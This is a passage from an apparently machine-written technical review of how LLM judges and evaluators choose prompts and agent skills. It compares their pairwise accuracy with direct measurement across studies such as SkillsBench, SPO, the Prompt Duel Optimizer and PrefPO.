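The rule works only as well as its estimates of *m* and *s*. Hu and Tang tested a version that took both from pilot runs. With 16 selection tasks, it did 2.1 points worse than keeping whatever scored better. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the result gives no reason to expect the rule to help when a system reuses the same few tasks for many decisions.

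### What measuring costs

The alternative to a judge is to run the target model and count successes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks this takes. For a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · variance / δ².

Suppose the target model passes about half its tasks and the instructions raise its pass rate by 3 percentage points, so δ = 0.03. If the runs with and without the instructions use different tasks, each condition contributes a variance of 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The test then needs about 4,400 runs in each condition, or 8,800 in all.

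Testing both conditions on the same tasks takes far fewer runs, because a task that passes or fails both times adds no noise. The variance of the per-task difference is the share of tasks whose outcome changes minus the square of the gain. If the instructions fix 9% of tasks and break 6%, 15% of outcomes change and the gain is 3 percentage points, so the variance is 0.15 − 0.03². The test then needs about 1,300 tasks, or 2,600 runs.

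Experiments on skills are often much smaller. *SkillsBench*, for example, used 87 tasks. The xlsx skill experiment used 200, and with that many tasks such a test can reliably detect only gains of about 7.5 points or more, which is not far below the changes of 8.5 to 10 points observed there. Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), 13 runs of each task gave only as much information as one to five independent tasks, depending on the model and the outcome.

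Choosing the best candidate takes far fewer runs than proving that it helps. Suppose any two of the five candidates in the example lead to different outcomes on 15% of tasks. Running all five on the same 72 tasks (360 runs) would then rank them about as well as a judge with *r* = 0.68 would, for an expected gain of 4.4 points. Running them on 300 tasks (1,500 runs) would raise the expected gain to 5.1 points.

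The winner's score on the tasks used to choose it tends to overstate its gain, an effect called the optimizer's curse, so an unbiased estimate needs new tasks. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain.

### Replacing measurement or shortening the list

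Whether the extra accuracy of measuring is worth its cost depends on how often the instructions will be used. In the example, measuring on 300 tasks gains 0.7 points more than using the judge with *r* = 0.68. If a success is worth ten times the cost of a run, the 1,500 runs recover their cost after about 21,000 uses. A user with one workbook to fix should let the judge decide, as long as most candidates of that kind help and the judge has ranked similar ones well for the same target model. Otherwise, an empty prompt may be safer.

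When instructions will serve many tasks, or could do serious harm, the judge should only shorten the list. With 20 candidates that have the same mean and spread as before, a judge with *r* = 0.68 that made the final choice itself would gain 5.8 points. If the five candidates it rated highest were then measured exactly and the best of them chosen, the gain would be about 7.3, close to the 7.6 from measuring all 20. In practice the measurement is not exact, but giving more runs to the candidates that are hardest to separate can make it more efficient.

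The list should not be too short. Zuk and colleagues found that noise changes which items are in a top group much more than it changes pairwise order, so a judge with respectable pairwise accuracy can still leave out the best candidate. But measuring the listed candidates limits the loss from a poor judge. If the judge with *r* = −0.11 picked the five candidates, choosing the best of them by exact measurement would still gain about 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 from a random five. The same judge would gain about 1.4 points by choosing one of all 20 candidates without measurement.

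## Tests in which the judge reads only the instructions

In tests so far, judges that read only the instructions have scored anywhere from worse than guessing to about 74% pairwise accuracy. Most of the difference comes from what the experimenter asked the judge to look for.

### Choosing between two skills

Huang and colleagues measured how skills written by five models changed the scores of six target models in five domains, which makes 150 combinations of writer, target model and domain. The writer read the records of a target model's attempts, noted up to three patterns in each, merged the patterns in groups of ten, and wrote one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The target model then did new tasks three times with the skill and three times without it. The skill lowered the score in 37 of the 150 combinations, or 25%.

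| Domain | Average net gain | Pairings with negative transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld) | +0.5 | 14 of 30 |
| Spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) | +3.6 | 4 of 30 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | +2.1 | 4 of 30 |
| Questions that need web search (SEAL-0) | +2.3 | 10 of 30 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL-v4) | +2.9 | 5 of 30 |

A model's own ability at the tasks was a poor guide to how much the skills it wrote would help. Without a skill, GPT-5.4 had the highest spreadsheet score of the six target models, but the spreadsheet skills it wrote produced the lowest average gain, 1.7 points. Those written by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, produced the highest, 5.9 points.

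Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge pairs of skills that different writers had produced for the same target model and domain, with the order randomized within each pair. They excluded pairs whose gains differed by half a point or less, which left 151. GPT-5.4 picked the better skill in 70 of these (46.4%). With that many pairs, guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%.

Accuracy fell to 15.8% on pairs whose gains differed by at least five points, even though large differences should be easier to spot. Huang and colleagues conclude that the skill that reads better often performs worse.

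They do not state how many pairs the 15.8% is based on, but their published gains allow an estimate. The five domains contain 261 pairs more than half a point apart, far more than 151. The household, spreadsheet and software domains contain 153, so the test probably used those three. Those domains include 20 pairs at least five points apart, one at exactly 5.00. Leaving that one out gives 19 pairs, and 3 out of 19 is 15.8%.

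If those 19 pairs were independent, a guessing judge would get three or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time. But the pairs are closely related. Of the 20 large-gap pairs, 18 are about spreadsheets, and six of those are for a single target model, Gemini-3.1-Pro. In all six, a skill by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini did worse than a skill by one of the other three writers, so a judge that consistently preferred the OpenAI models' writing would get all six wrong. Fifteen of the 20 pairs compare an OpenAI model's skill with one by another company's model, and the OpenAI model's skill did worse in 12 of them.

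The judge was itself GPT-5.4, so the 15.8% may partly reflect a preference for familiar writing. On the remaining 132 pairs, the judge chose correctly about 67 times, or 51%. There is good evidence that GPT-5.4 could not tell better skills from worse ones by reading them. The evidence that skills that read well tend to perform poorly is much weaker, because it depends on a few spreadsheet skills.

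The judge's prompt also left out the target model, the task and the origin of the skills, though a skill's origin affects how well it works. When Huang and colleagues varied the attempts that a writer learned from, skills based only on failed attempts were consistently the worst. In another experiment, a spreadsheet skill drawn from GPT-5.4's attempts helped all six target models, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while one drawn from the attempts of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

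### Criteria taken from measured gains

Huang and colleagues then tried to find out what the judge should have been looking for:

1. GPT-5.4 compared the better and the worse skill in 17 pairs with large gaps, and listed how they differed.
2. It merged those differences into seven candidate criteria.
3. For each criterion, Huang and colleagues counted how often a comparison on that criterion alone favoured the skill with the higher gain.
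4. They kept the three criteria with the highest counts, which they call the validated rubric.

| Criterion | Favoured the better skill | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gives step-level procedures that refer to the domain's own objects and tools | 66.0% | Yes |
| Identifies why agents fail, not just that they fail | 65.5% | Yes |
| Forbids specific harmful actions | 64.6% | Yes |
| Explains how tools and objects actually behave | 63.2% | No |
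| Covers specific edge cases | 63.0% | No |
| Addresses what the evaluation measures | 56.2% | No |
| Says when to change approach | 47.5% | No |

When GPT-5.4 scored the same 151 pairs on the three criteria and combined the scores, its accuracy rose to 73.8%. It was now right on more than half of the large-gap pairs.

The paper doesn't report testing the judge on pairs that played no part in choosing the criteria. The 17 pairs came from the same matrix of results as the 151, and the counts that decided which criteria to keep probably did too. Using the 17 pairs can't have inflated the overall result much, because even if the judge got all of them right, it would still have been right on about 70% of the others. Keeping the top three of seven criteria can't have inflated it much either, because the top five were within three points of one another. The large-gap result is weaker evidence,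 because many of the 19 or so pairs behind it were probably among the 17.

A bigger problem is that the same five models wrote all the skills. Suppose a judge knew only which model wrote each skill. It could rank the five models by average gain in each domain and always pick the skill by the higher-ranked model. Using the published gains for the household, spreadsheet and software domains, this rule picks the better skill in 109 of 153 pairs, or 71%.

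The rule benefits from hindsight, because the writers' averages come from the same results. But the rubric had some hindsight too, and it did only slightly better than the rule. The guided judge may therefore have learned to recognise the style of the better writers. That would still help in choosing between writers, but not between two drafts by one model. A test with new writers, or with several skills by the same writer, could show whether this is what happened.

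In a separate test, Huang and colleagues used the criteria to write skills. They added the validated rubric to a writer's prompt and compared the new skills with the originals for three target models in the household, spreadsheet and software domains. As a control, they used a generic rubric that GPT-5.4 produced when asked what makes a good skill. That rubric's seven criteria are clarity, completeness, conciseness, logical structure, formatting, neutral tone and generality.

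Skills written with the validated rubric beat the originals in all nine combinations of model and domain, by 1.55 points on average, though five of the nine improvements were one point or less. If the combinations were independent and the rubric made no difference, the chance of nine improvements would be 1 in 512. Skills written with the generic rubric did worse than the originals in six combinations and scored 0.59 points lower on average across all nine. The average fell mainly because GPT-5.4's score on spreadsheets dropped by 6.0 points. Scores in the other eight combinations rose by 0.1 points on average, so the generic rubric looks ineffective rather than harmful.

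The writing test is stronger evidence for the criteria than the judging test, because it used newly written skills and scored them by the target models' results. But it reused the domains and test tasks from which the criteria were developed. It also doesn't show that adding an improved skill won't lower a model's score. Qwen3.5-35B scored 57.2% on the household tasks with no skill, 53.7% with the original skill and 54.1% with the improved one, so a judge should have rejected both skills even if it correctly ranked the improved one higher.

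### Concrete advice and fluent advice

The pairs that Huang and colleagues analysed include the Python passage and the general passage from the spreadsheet example. The Python passage, which helped GPT-5.4 much more, meets all three validated criteria, and the general passage meets none.

| Problem | Python passage | General passage |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Nothing will calculate them here, so work out the number in Python and write that | Settle whether the user wants formulas or values |
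| Deleting rows | Work from the bottom up, so that the remaining row numbers don't shift | Keep changes inside the intended scope |
| Finding the right cells | Search for the column headers and never hardcode cell references | Use headers and labels, and don't rely on fixed coordinates |

The general passage is clear, well ordered and applicable to many tasks, so it should do well on the generic rubric. Its advice on finding cells is as good as the Python passage's. It also raises the right question about formulas, but leaves the model to decide whether to write them. GPT-5.4 tended to write them, and the Python passage changed that choice.

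This suggests why the two rubrics perform so differently. Any capable model can write clearly and order its points sensibly, so the generic criteria barely separate candidates when capable models wrote them all. A text can meet the validated criteria only by including specific information about how the task goes wrong. The target model may lack that information, so these criteria come closer to measuring need.

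Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite one spreadsheet skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain prose, keeping the content the same. The format made no detectable difference to the results of any of the six target models, but changing the writer made a clear difference for five of them. A judge that prefers checklists is therefore responding to something that didn't detectably affect results in this test.

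Concrete advice can still be wrong, and a judge that only reads it may not notice. "Nothing will calculate the formulas" is true of the harness, but it would be bad advice in one that runs a spreadsheet program. The criteria also don't cover whether the target model can follow the advice. The exam-scheduling skills that recommended integer programming were specific enough, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash timed out trying to follow them. In the spreadsheet experiments, some skills led Qwen3.5-9B to edit workbooks in place instead of rewriting them. This preserved more of the workbooks' structure, but the extra steps gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

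### Checking a skill against the steps of a task

A judge that sees the task can compare what the task requires with what the skill provides. Cheng and colleagues tested this on 23 tasks, each with five candidate skills from public marketplaces. They retrieved 50 skills by keyword and by similarity of meaning, then kept the five that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked most relevant after reading the task and each skill's main file.

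Cheng and colleagues then reranked the same five. Claude broke each task into basic operations, such as removing incomplete rows or converting units, and labelled the skill's support for each operation:

- **Full (1):** the agent only has to fill in the task's own details.
- **Partial (0.5):** the skill helps, but the agent must work out part of the method.
- **Absent (0):** the skill offers nothing for this operation.
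- **Conflicting (−1):** the skill's procedure breaks one of the task's rules.

The skill's score is the average over all the operations. If a task has eight operations and a skill fully supports four, partly supports two, omits one and conflicts on one, it scores (4 + 1 + 0 − 1)/8, or 0.5.

Three combinations of model and harness had already run every task three times with each candidate, so reranking only changed which results counted as the first choice:

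| Model and harness | No skill | Average of the five candidates | First choice by relevance | First choice by operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 40.3% | 42.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 39.1% | 40.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 20.3% |

Ranking the top five skills by relevance was hardly better than picking one at random. It beat the candidates' average by less than two points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and fell two points below it for Qwen. The five had already been ranked as the most relevant of 37,596 skills, so relevance probably couldn't improve the choice much further.

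Reranking by operations improved on the relevance ranking by 4.35, 4.35 and 5.80 points. Each combination had 69 runs (23 tasks, three runs each), so these gains are three, three and four extra passes. A single task that went from failing all three runs to passing all three would add 4.35 points.

Few tasks could contribute to the gain, because the five candidates had different pass rates in only 27 of the 69 combinations of task, model and harness, an average of nine tasks per model. If those nine tasks were coin-flips, the difference in passes between two equally good sets of skills would have a standard deviation of about 3.7, as large as the gains themselves. All three models improved, which adds some confidence, but less than three separate experiments would, because the same reranking of the same tasks produced all three gains. Cheng and colleagues also designed the method after seeing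 results on these tasks, and say that it needs testing on others.

A larger experiment had a similar result. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) scored the skills in a library using only the skills' descriptions and the tasks' instructions, then split the library at the median score. Agents that could retrieve only from the higher-scoring half completed 15.4% of 417 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark for using everyday apps, compared with 10.2% for agents limited to the lower-scoring half. The higher-scoring half also did better in every comparison on two other benchmarks. Text alone can therefore help predict which skills are useful when the score accounts for the tasks. However, choosing the better half of a library is easier than choosing the best of five similar skills.

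A judge can also rate coverage as a whole. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 the task and all the retrieved skills, and has it rate their combined coverage from 1 to 5, where 5 means that an agent "has everything it needs". Cheng and colleagues' labels make it easier to see why a skill lost points. Neither method accounts for whether the model could have done the steps without the skills, so an operation that a model always gets right counts as much as one that it always gets wrong.

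Both methods also give a skill the same score for every target model, which limits them if models benefit from different skills. In a separate part of their study, Cheng and colleagues ran 87 tasks with and without the supplied skills in nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the tasks (37%), the same skills raised the pass rate in some combinations and lowered it in others.

Chance explains part of that figure. If a skill had no effect on a task that every model passes half the time, three runs with the skill and three without in each of nine combinations would still show at least one gain and at least one loss about 95% of the time. In *SkillEval*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 18 combinations of model and harness, measuring how often two combinations agreed on which of two tasks had gained more from its skills. They counted only differences of at least a third in the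 pass rate. The combinations agreed 72% of the time on average, though the least similar two agreed only 39% of the time. A single score for all models is thus a reasonable first guess, but it will be wrong for some.

### Scoring the document alone

In many checks on published skills, a judge reads the document and rates its quality without looking at any task. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with agents' results at NVIDIA. A model rated each skill from 0 to 10 on nine criteria, including the clarity of the instructions, the quality of the examples and a professional tone. Agents then did tasks with and without the skill.

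For the 62 skills that had both a judge's rating and a measured improvement, the rank correlation between the two was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.22. That interval corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between about 41% and 58%. A simple program that checked about fifty rules of format and documentation did no better, with a correlation of −0.02.

These figures don't directly show how well the judge would choose between candidates for one task. Each skill had its own test tasks, so a well-written skill could show little improvement because the agent found its tasks easy. The judge never saw the tasks and could not allow for that. The measure of improvement was also broader than net gain, since it averaged six scores, including some for whether the agent read the expected skill file and followed its workflow. In the wider collection, 86% of the 145 skills passed the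 judge's rubric, leaving few bad ones to identify. The study still shows that a high rating for writing quality is not evidence that a skill will help.

The ratings also depend on which model gives them. When Kevin and colleagues had two Claude models and a smaller in-house model rate the same 145 skills, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by about 1.5 points out of 10. The three ranked the skills in mostly the same order, but a rule such as "add any skill rated 7 or higher" would accept different skills with different judges. Kevin and colleagues did not measure how much their judges differed when grading the agents' work.

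### Evaluators trained to predict results

Researchers can also train an evaluator to score the text. Han and colleagues base theirs on a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading, instead of asking a model for a rating. They collected pairs of skills that differ mainly in one property, such as how specific the technical details are, and recorded the activity for both. The average difference in activity between the stronger and weaker skills gives a direction for that property, and a new skill's score is how far its activity lies in that direction. They score six properties this way, including a complete workflow, explicit inputs and outputs, and awareness of failures.

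This makes the scores stable. Scoring the same document again gives the same number. Changing blank lines and list markers reversed the order of at most 5% of the test pairs for any property. When Han and colleagues replaced the scoring model, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.81 to 0.95, with the highest agreement between models of the same family.

On tasks from SkillsBench, five of the six scores also had correlations between 0.779 and 0.787 with the change in GPT-5.5's pass rate. A judge whose scores tracked gains that closely would be very good, but this result is hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.03 in the NVIDIA study.

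The choice of skills is probably part of the explanation. The NVIDIA skills were in real use, while Han and colleagues' comparison mixed good examples with bad ones, including skills stripped of their technical details and skills whose main text came from a different skill. Any score that separates the two groups will correlate with the gains, even if it can't rank the skills within either group. The five correlations are also suspiciously similar for scores meant to measure different things, and a prediction from all the scores together did worse, at 0.716. A correlation calculated from the good examples alone would better show whether the scores help in choosing among plausible candidates.

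Han and colleagues also tested whether the scores help a model rewrite weak skills. Average performance rose from 18.6% to 38.3% when the model rewrote the skills without seeing the scores, and to 48.1% when it saw them. Rewriting alone accounted for most of the improvement, but the scores seem to have added almost ten points.

A score for the document alone can't show how the document's effect varies from task to task. In the same study, the same xlsx skill made almost no difference on some tasks and a large difference on others, and its effects on the pass rate spanned 66.7 points.

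Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation-Instructed Framework for Query-Dependent Prompt Optimization*, trained an evaluator that reads the question as well as the prompt. They generated 11,530 prompts for questions in logic, science and law, and ran each ten times on LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta. A prompt counted as good if the model answered correctly more than half the time. They then trained another copy of the model to predict whether a prompt was good without running it. On the 20% of prompts held out of training, it was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier type of evaluator.

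The 83.7% is not a pairwise accuracy, and it may be a poor measure of how well the evaluator can tell which prompts help. Almost any prompt gets correct answers to an easy question, so an evaluator can predict many of the labels by recognising easy questions. Chen and colleagues' own analysis suggests that theirs did so to some extent. Of the four intermediate properties it learned to estimate, the one with the most weight (32.7%) was how uncertain the model's answers to the question were without any prompt. The paper also doesn't report whether all the prompts for a given question were kept together in either the training set or the test set. If they weren't, the evaluator could have learned during training how hard the test questions were.

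The study does independently support the finding about fluent text. Chen and colleagues began with eight measures of a prompt and its question, including a language model's ratings for clarity, coherence and specificity. They dropped all three ratings, which predicted success only weakly. Putting all the discarded measures back lowered the evaluator's accuracy from 83.7% to 79.6%. A rating for specific wording is different from a check for steps that name the domain's tools and failures, so the weak result for specificity need not contradict what Huang and colleagues found.

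When the evaluator guided a system that rewrote prompts, scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the evaluator was not trained on, rose by five points for two LLaMA models and six for GPT-4o. With 100 test questions, that is five or six more correct answers. Before such an evaluator could judge supplemental instructions, researchers would have to train it on net gains, so that the training did not credit a prompt for questions the model answered correctly without it.

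## Tests in which the judge compares the outputs

In output-based judging, the target model does sample tasks under each candidate instruction, and the judge compares the results. The tasks need no answer key, so the method suits a user who has plenty of questions but no checked answers.

The evidence comes from prompt optimization, in which a system writes and tests many versions of the text included with every question of a given type. These texts are usually short and the tasks are mostly single questions, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for twenty minutes with files and tools.

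### Agreement in place of an answer key

*GLaPE* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2024), an early method, scored prompts without a judge. GPT-3.5 answered each question ten times under each prompt, and the prompt's score was based on how often the most common answer came up. Consistency is some evidence of accuracy because right answers tend to recur more than wrong ones, but a prompt that leads to the same wrong answer every time also gets a perfect score.

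GLaPE partly corrects for this by comparing prompts. In its worked example, two prompts lead to the right answer, 31, with consistencies of 100% and 70%. Three others lead to a wrong answer, 36, with consistencies of 70%, 40% and 30%. The method moves the scores of prompts that share an answer closer together, which lowers the score of the most consistent wrong prompt from 70 to about 50. This can't help when every prompt leads to the same wrong answer.

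The rank correlation between GLaPE's scores and accuracy was 0.88 on two of eight benchmarks, but 0.04 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.18 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5's wrong answers were almost as consistent as its right ones (91% and 95%). Under almost every prompt, it denied that the singer Iggy Pop was named after his father, even while explaining that both were called James Newell Osterberg.

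### Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, used a judge instead of agreement. Their system, SPO, starts with a plain prompt, such as "Please think step by step", and three questions without answers. It then repeats this loop, usually ten times:

1. **Rewrite.** A model reads the best prompt so far and the outputs it led to, and writes a new version.
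2. **Run.** The target model answers the three questions with the new prompt.
3. **Compare.** The judge reads the task's requirements and both sets of outputs, and picks the set that meets them better. It does this four times, with the order randomized.
4. **Keep the winner.** The preferred prompt goes into the next round.

A round takes eight model calls: one to rewrite, three to answer and four to judge.

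With GPT-4o-mini as both target and judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rewriter, SPO averaged 66.9 on five benchmarks, up from 63.8 for its starting prompt. OPRO, the best of five methods that use answer keys, averaged 66.6, which is too close to SPO's score to rank the two. SPO cost $0.15 per benchmark, while the other methods cost between $2.71 and $13.14. Much of that saving comes from using only three questions, whereas OPRO scores every prompt on the whole training set. Checking three labelled answers would also be cheap.

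These results don't isolate the judge's effect, because the experiments include no version that accepts rewrites at random for comparison. In one published run, the judge accepted five of ten rewrites, but the record gives the wording of the rewrites without their accuracy.

Changing the judge gave unclear results. On a navigation task, GPT-4o-mini scored 97.8 when it was its own judge and 95.0 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged. However, with Claude 3 Haiku as the target, two tables in the paper give different scores (82.0 and 89.7) for what should be the same combination of models. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence about which judge is better.

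Scores on the navigation task rose at first as the judge received more questions, then levelled off or fell. Xiang and colleagues suggest that long comparisons make the judge less reliable.

### The Prompt Duel Optimizer

SPO keeps only one prompt at a time, so one wrong verdict can permanently discard the best prompt. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts and accumulates results across comparisons. In each comparison, or duel, the target model answers one question under two prompts, and the judge picks the better output.

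On multiple-choice tasks, the judge decides which output is right if their answers differ, and compares their reasoning if the answers are the same. On open-ended questions, it considers accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity.

A prompt's Copeland score is the number of other prompts that it beats in more than half of their duels. Suppose that three prompts have fought 150 duels, in six rounds of 25. The numbers here are invented:

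| Prompt | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 28 of 50 | 57 of 75 | 2 |
| B | 22 of 50 | – | 15 of 25 | 1 |
| C | 18 of 75 | 10 of 25 | – | 0 |

A leads, but its lead over B is small. The next duels will be more useful between those two than between A and C. This matters more in a larger pool. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, so 25 duels for each pair would take 4,750 verdicts. Wu and colleagues allow 750, and use a method called Double Thompson Sampling to choose each round's pair. In round 7 of the example, it works like this:

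1. **Set aside prompts that are unlikely to lead.** The method adds a margin for uncertainty to each win rate, √(1.2 · ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the round and *n* is the number of duels between that pair. The margin is 22 percentage points for A and B, 18 for A and C, and 31 for B and C. With the margins added, A and B could each still beat both of the others. C's win rate against A reaches only 24 + 18 = 42%, so C cannot be the first pick.
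2. **Pick the first prompt.** For A and B, the method draws a plausible win rate against each opponent at random, from a Beta distribution with parameters wins + 1 and losses + 1. This distribution narrows as duels accumulate. Suppose A draws 53% against B and 74% against C, while B draws 47% against A and 63% against C. A beats two opponents in its draws and B beats one, so the method picks A. With luckier draws it would pick B.
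3. **Pick the opponent.** Only prompts that A has not clearly beaten are eligible. A's win rate minus the margin is 56 − 22 = 34% against B, which is below half, so B is eligible. Against C it is 76 − 18 = 58%, so C is not. If several prompts were eligible, a second set of random draws would decide among them.
4. **Duel.** A and B meet on 25 more questions, and the method updates the table.

If B won 16 of those duels, it would lead A by 38 to 37. B's Copeland score would rise to 2 and A's would fall to 1.

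The Copeland score ignores the size of a win, so 38 to 37 counts as much as 57 to 18. *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that also uses the size of each win. Its judge rates each pair on a five-point scale, once in each order. The system then estimates a strength θ for each prompt in a final group, such that prompt A's expected share of wins against prompt B is e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)). It also needs no answer keys, and it outperformed existing prompt optimizers.

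The Prompt Duel Optimizer also writes new prompts while it runs. After rounds 10 and 20, it drops the ten prompts with the lowest Copeland scores and adds ten variations on the leading prompts. A variation might add guidance, change a few words, shift the emphasis or include worked examples. Wu and colleagues ran 16 tasks with and without this step. The step clearly improved the final prompt on eight tasks, by about 1 to 6 points, and made no clear difference on the rest.

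### How good the chosen prompts were

In the main experiments on the Prompt Duel Optimizer, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the prompts, did the tasks and judged the duels between prompts. The chosen prompts were then scored against an answer key on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The optimizer was compared with SPO, two standard reasoning prompts and no added prompt, and it had the best score on 13 of the tasks.

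The net gains over no added prompt varied by task. The gain was 17.6 points on Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth. It was 16.4 points on Geometric, which asks what shape a set of drawing commands produces, and 14.2 on Tracking-7, which follows seven objects as they change places. On most other tasks the gain was below five points. On two tasks the chosen prompt lowered the score, by 2.8 and 1.7 points, though the smaller loss could be due to chance. All the candidates were written instructions, so the judge could not choose an empty prompt.

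Wu and colleagues came close to isolating the judge's effect in one experiment. They fixed a pool of 20 prompts with known accuracy and tracked the true rank of the leading prompt. With a perfect judge, the best prompt was found by the fourth round. With Llama as the judge, the leading prompt reached rank 2 on Tracking-7 and about 2.5 on Web of Lies, but stayed between 6 and 8 on Geometric. Random picks would average rank 10.5, so the judge helped on all three tasks, though much less on Geometric.

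Geometric also had the largest gap between choosing a prompt with the judge and choosing it by measured accuracy. When Wu and colleagues picked from the same candidates by accuracy on labelled questions, their choice scored 71.2% on new questions. The judge's choice scored 59.8%, 11.4 points lower and also below SPO's 65.0%. On most other tasks the gap was under four points.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether duels are better than separate ratings. For each of four types of question from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, they had two judge models choose among 50 prompts using both methods. The prompt chosen by duels scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons.

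*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) helps to explain why. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, first by rating each response from 0 to 100 and then by comparing the two directly. It used only about 20 different ratings, so 60% of the pairs were tied, compared with 4% under direct comparison. Choosing by ratings achieved 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have made over a random one, and choosing by direct comparison achieved 61%.

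Direct comparison probably helps less with prompts than with single responses, because average scores over many questions rarely tie. Landesberg also found that it did not always help when choosing among four responses with a limited number of comparisons.

### The judge must know which answer is right

When two prompts lead to different answers, a comparison of the outputs is useful only if the judge can tell which answer is correct. Wu and colleagues measured how often it could:

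| Judge | Geometric | Tracking-7 | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 98% | 99% |

Llama's 59% on Geometric is close to guessing, and its choices were worst on that task. When Claude judged the duels instead, the system found better prompts for Llama on Geometric than SPO did.

A judge's errors shrink the measured difference between two prompts. Suppose prompt A leads to a right answer and prompt B to a wrong one on 20% of questions, and the reverse is true on 10%, so A is 10 points better. A judge that picks the right answer 59% of the time picks A on 0.59 × 20 + 0.41 × 10 = 15.9% of these questions and B on 14.1%, which reduces A's lead to 1.8 points. With a judge that is right 87% of the time, the lead is 7.4 points.

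A judge with accuracy *q* multiplies the true difference by 2*q* − 1. The random variation between questions stays about the same, so a test scored by the judge requires roughly 1/(2*q* − 1)² times as many questions as one scored with an answer key. That is 1.8 times as many for Claude on Geometric and 31 times as many for Llama. Verdicts on pairs in which both outputs are right or both are wrong add noise.

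The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes favour neither prompt. If one prompt leads to wrong answers that look more convincing, such as workbooks full of uncalculated formulas, adding questions will only make the judge's preference for that prompt look more certain.

Judges are even less reliable when they compare reasoning. Wu and colleagues found only moderate evidence that, when both answers were right, the judge preferred the reasoning from the more accurate prompt. In one published example, it chose an explanation for being "more concise". The system often found better prompts when it gave verdicts on reasoning less weight, counting 0.7 of a win for the winner and 0.3 for the loser.

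*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) found the same limit with a stronger judge. GPT-5 compared GPT-4o's outputs under two prompts without seeing the prompts. In one task, GPT-4o had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, or whether the sentence leaves it unclear. Without an answer key, GPT-5 picked the better prompt for this task only 42% to 54% of the time, even though ties counted as correct. Reading more outputs did not help. GPT-5 then used its feedback from the comparison to rewrite the losing prompt, but the rewrites lowered that prompt's score by 3 to 5 points on average.

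GPT-5 could answer 72% of those questions itself. It may have judged so badly because two reasonable prompts lead to the same answer on most questions, and the rest are likely to be hard. A judge's overall score on a task can therefore overstate how well it will choose between prompts.

The judge can sometimes compare outputs without solving the task, because some outputs are easy to check. Singhal and colleagues also used IFEval-Hard, a set of writing tasks with rules such as a word limit or a banned letter. GPT-5 picked the better prompt for these tasks 82% of the time without an answer key.

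A system can satisfy explicit rules by restricting the outputs more than the user wanted. For example, a rewritten prompt might set a limit of 150 words when the task allows almost 200. A model that looked for such restrictions flagged 37% of PrefPO's prompts on IFEval-Hard and 86% of those from a competing system, TextGrad. It also flagged 13% of the original prompts, so these rates are more useful for comparing the systems than for counting such prompts exactly.

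Judging without answers looks better in Singhal and colleagues' overall results. Across nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, PrefPO averaged 87.5% with labelled examples and 83.9% without. But in both cases the system chose its final prompt by accuracy on a labelled validation set, so it could reject bad prompts that the judge had preferred.

### Re-scoring by other models and by people

The BIG-Bench Hard scores come from an answer key, so they aren't circular. The MS MARCO results needed more checking because Llama chose the prompts, wrote the final answers, and graded those answers from 1 to 5. Models can rate their own writing too highly, a bias called self-preference.

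Wu and colleagues therefore took ten prompts from the Prompt Duel Optimizer and ten from SPO, kept the answers that each had led to, and had models from other companies grade the same answers:

| Grader | Prompt Duel Optimizer | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
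| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The Prompt Duel Optimizer came out ahead with every grader, which is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on Llama grading its own choices.

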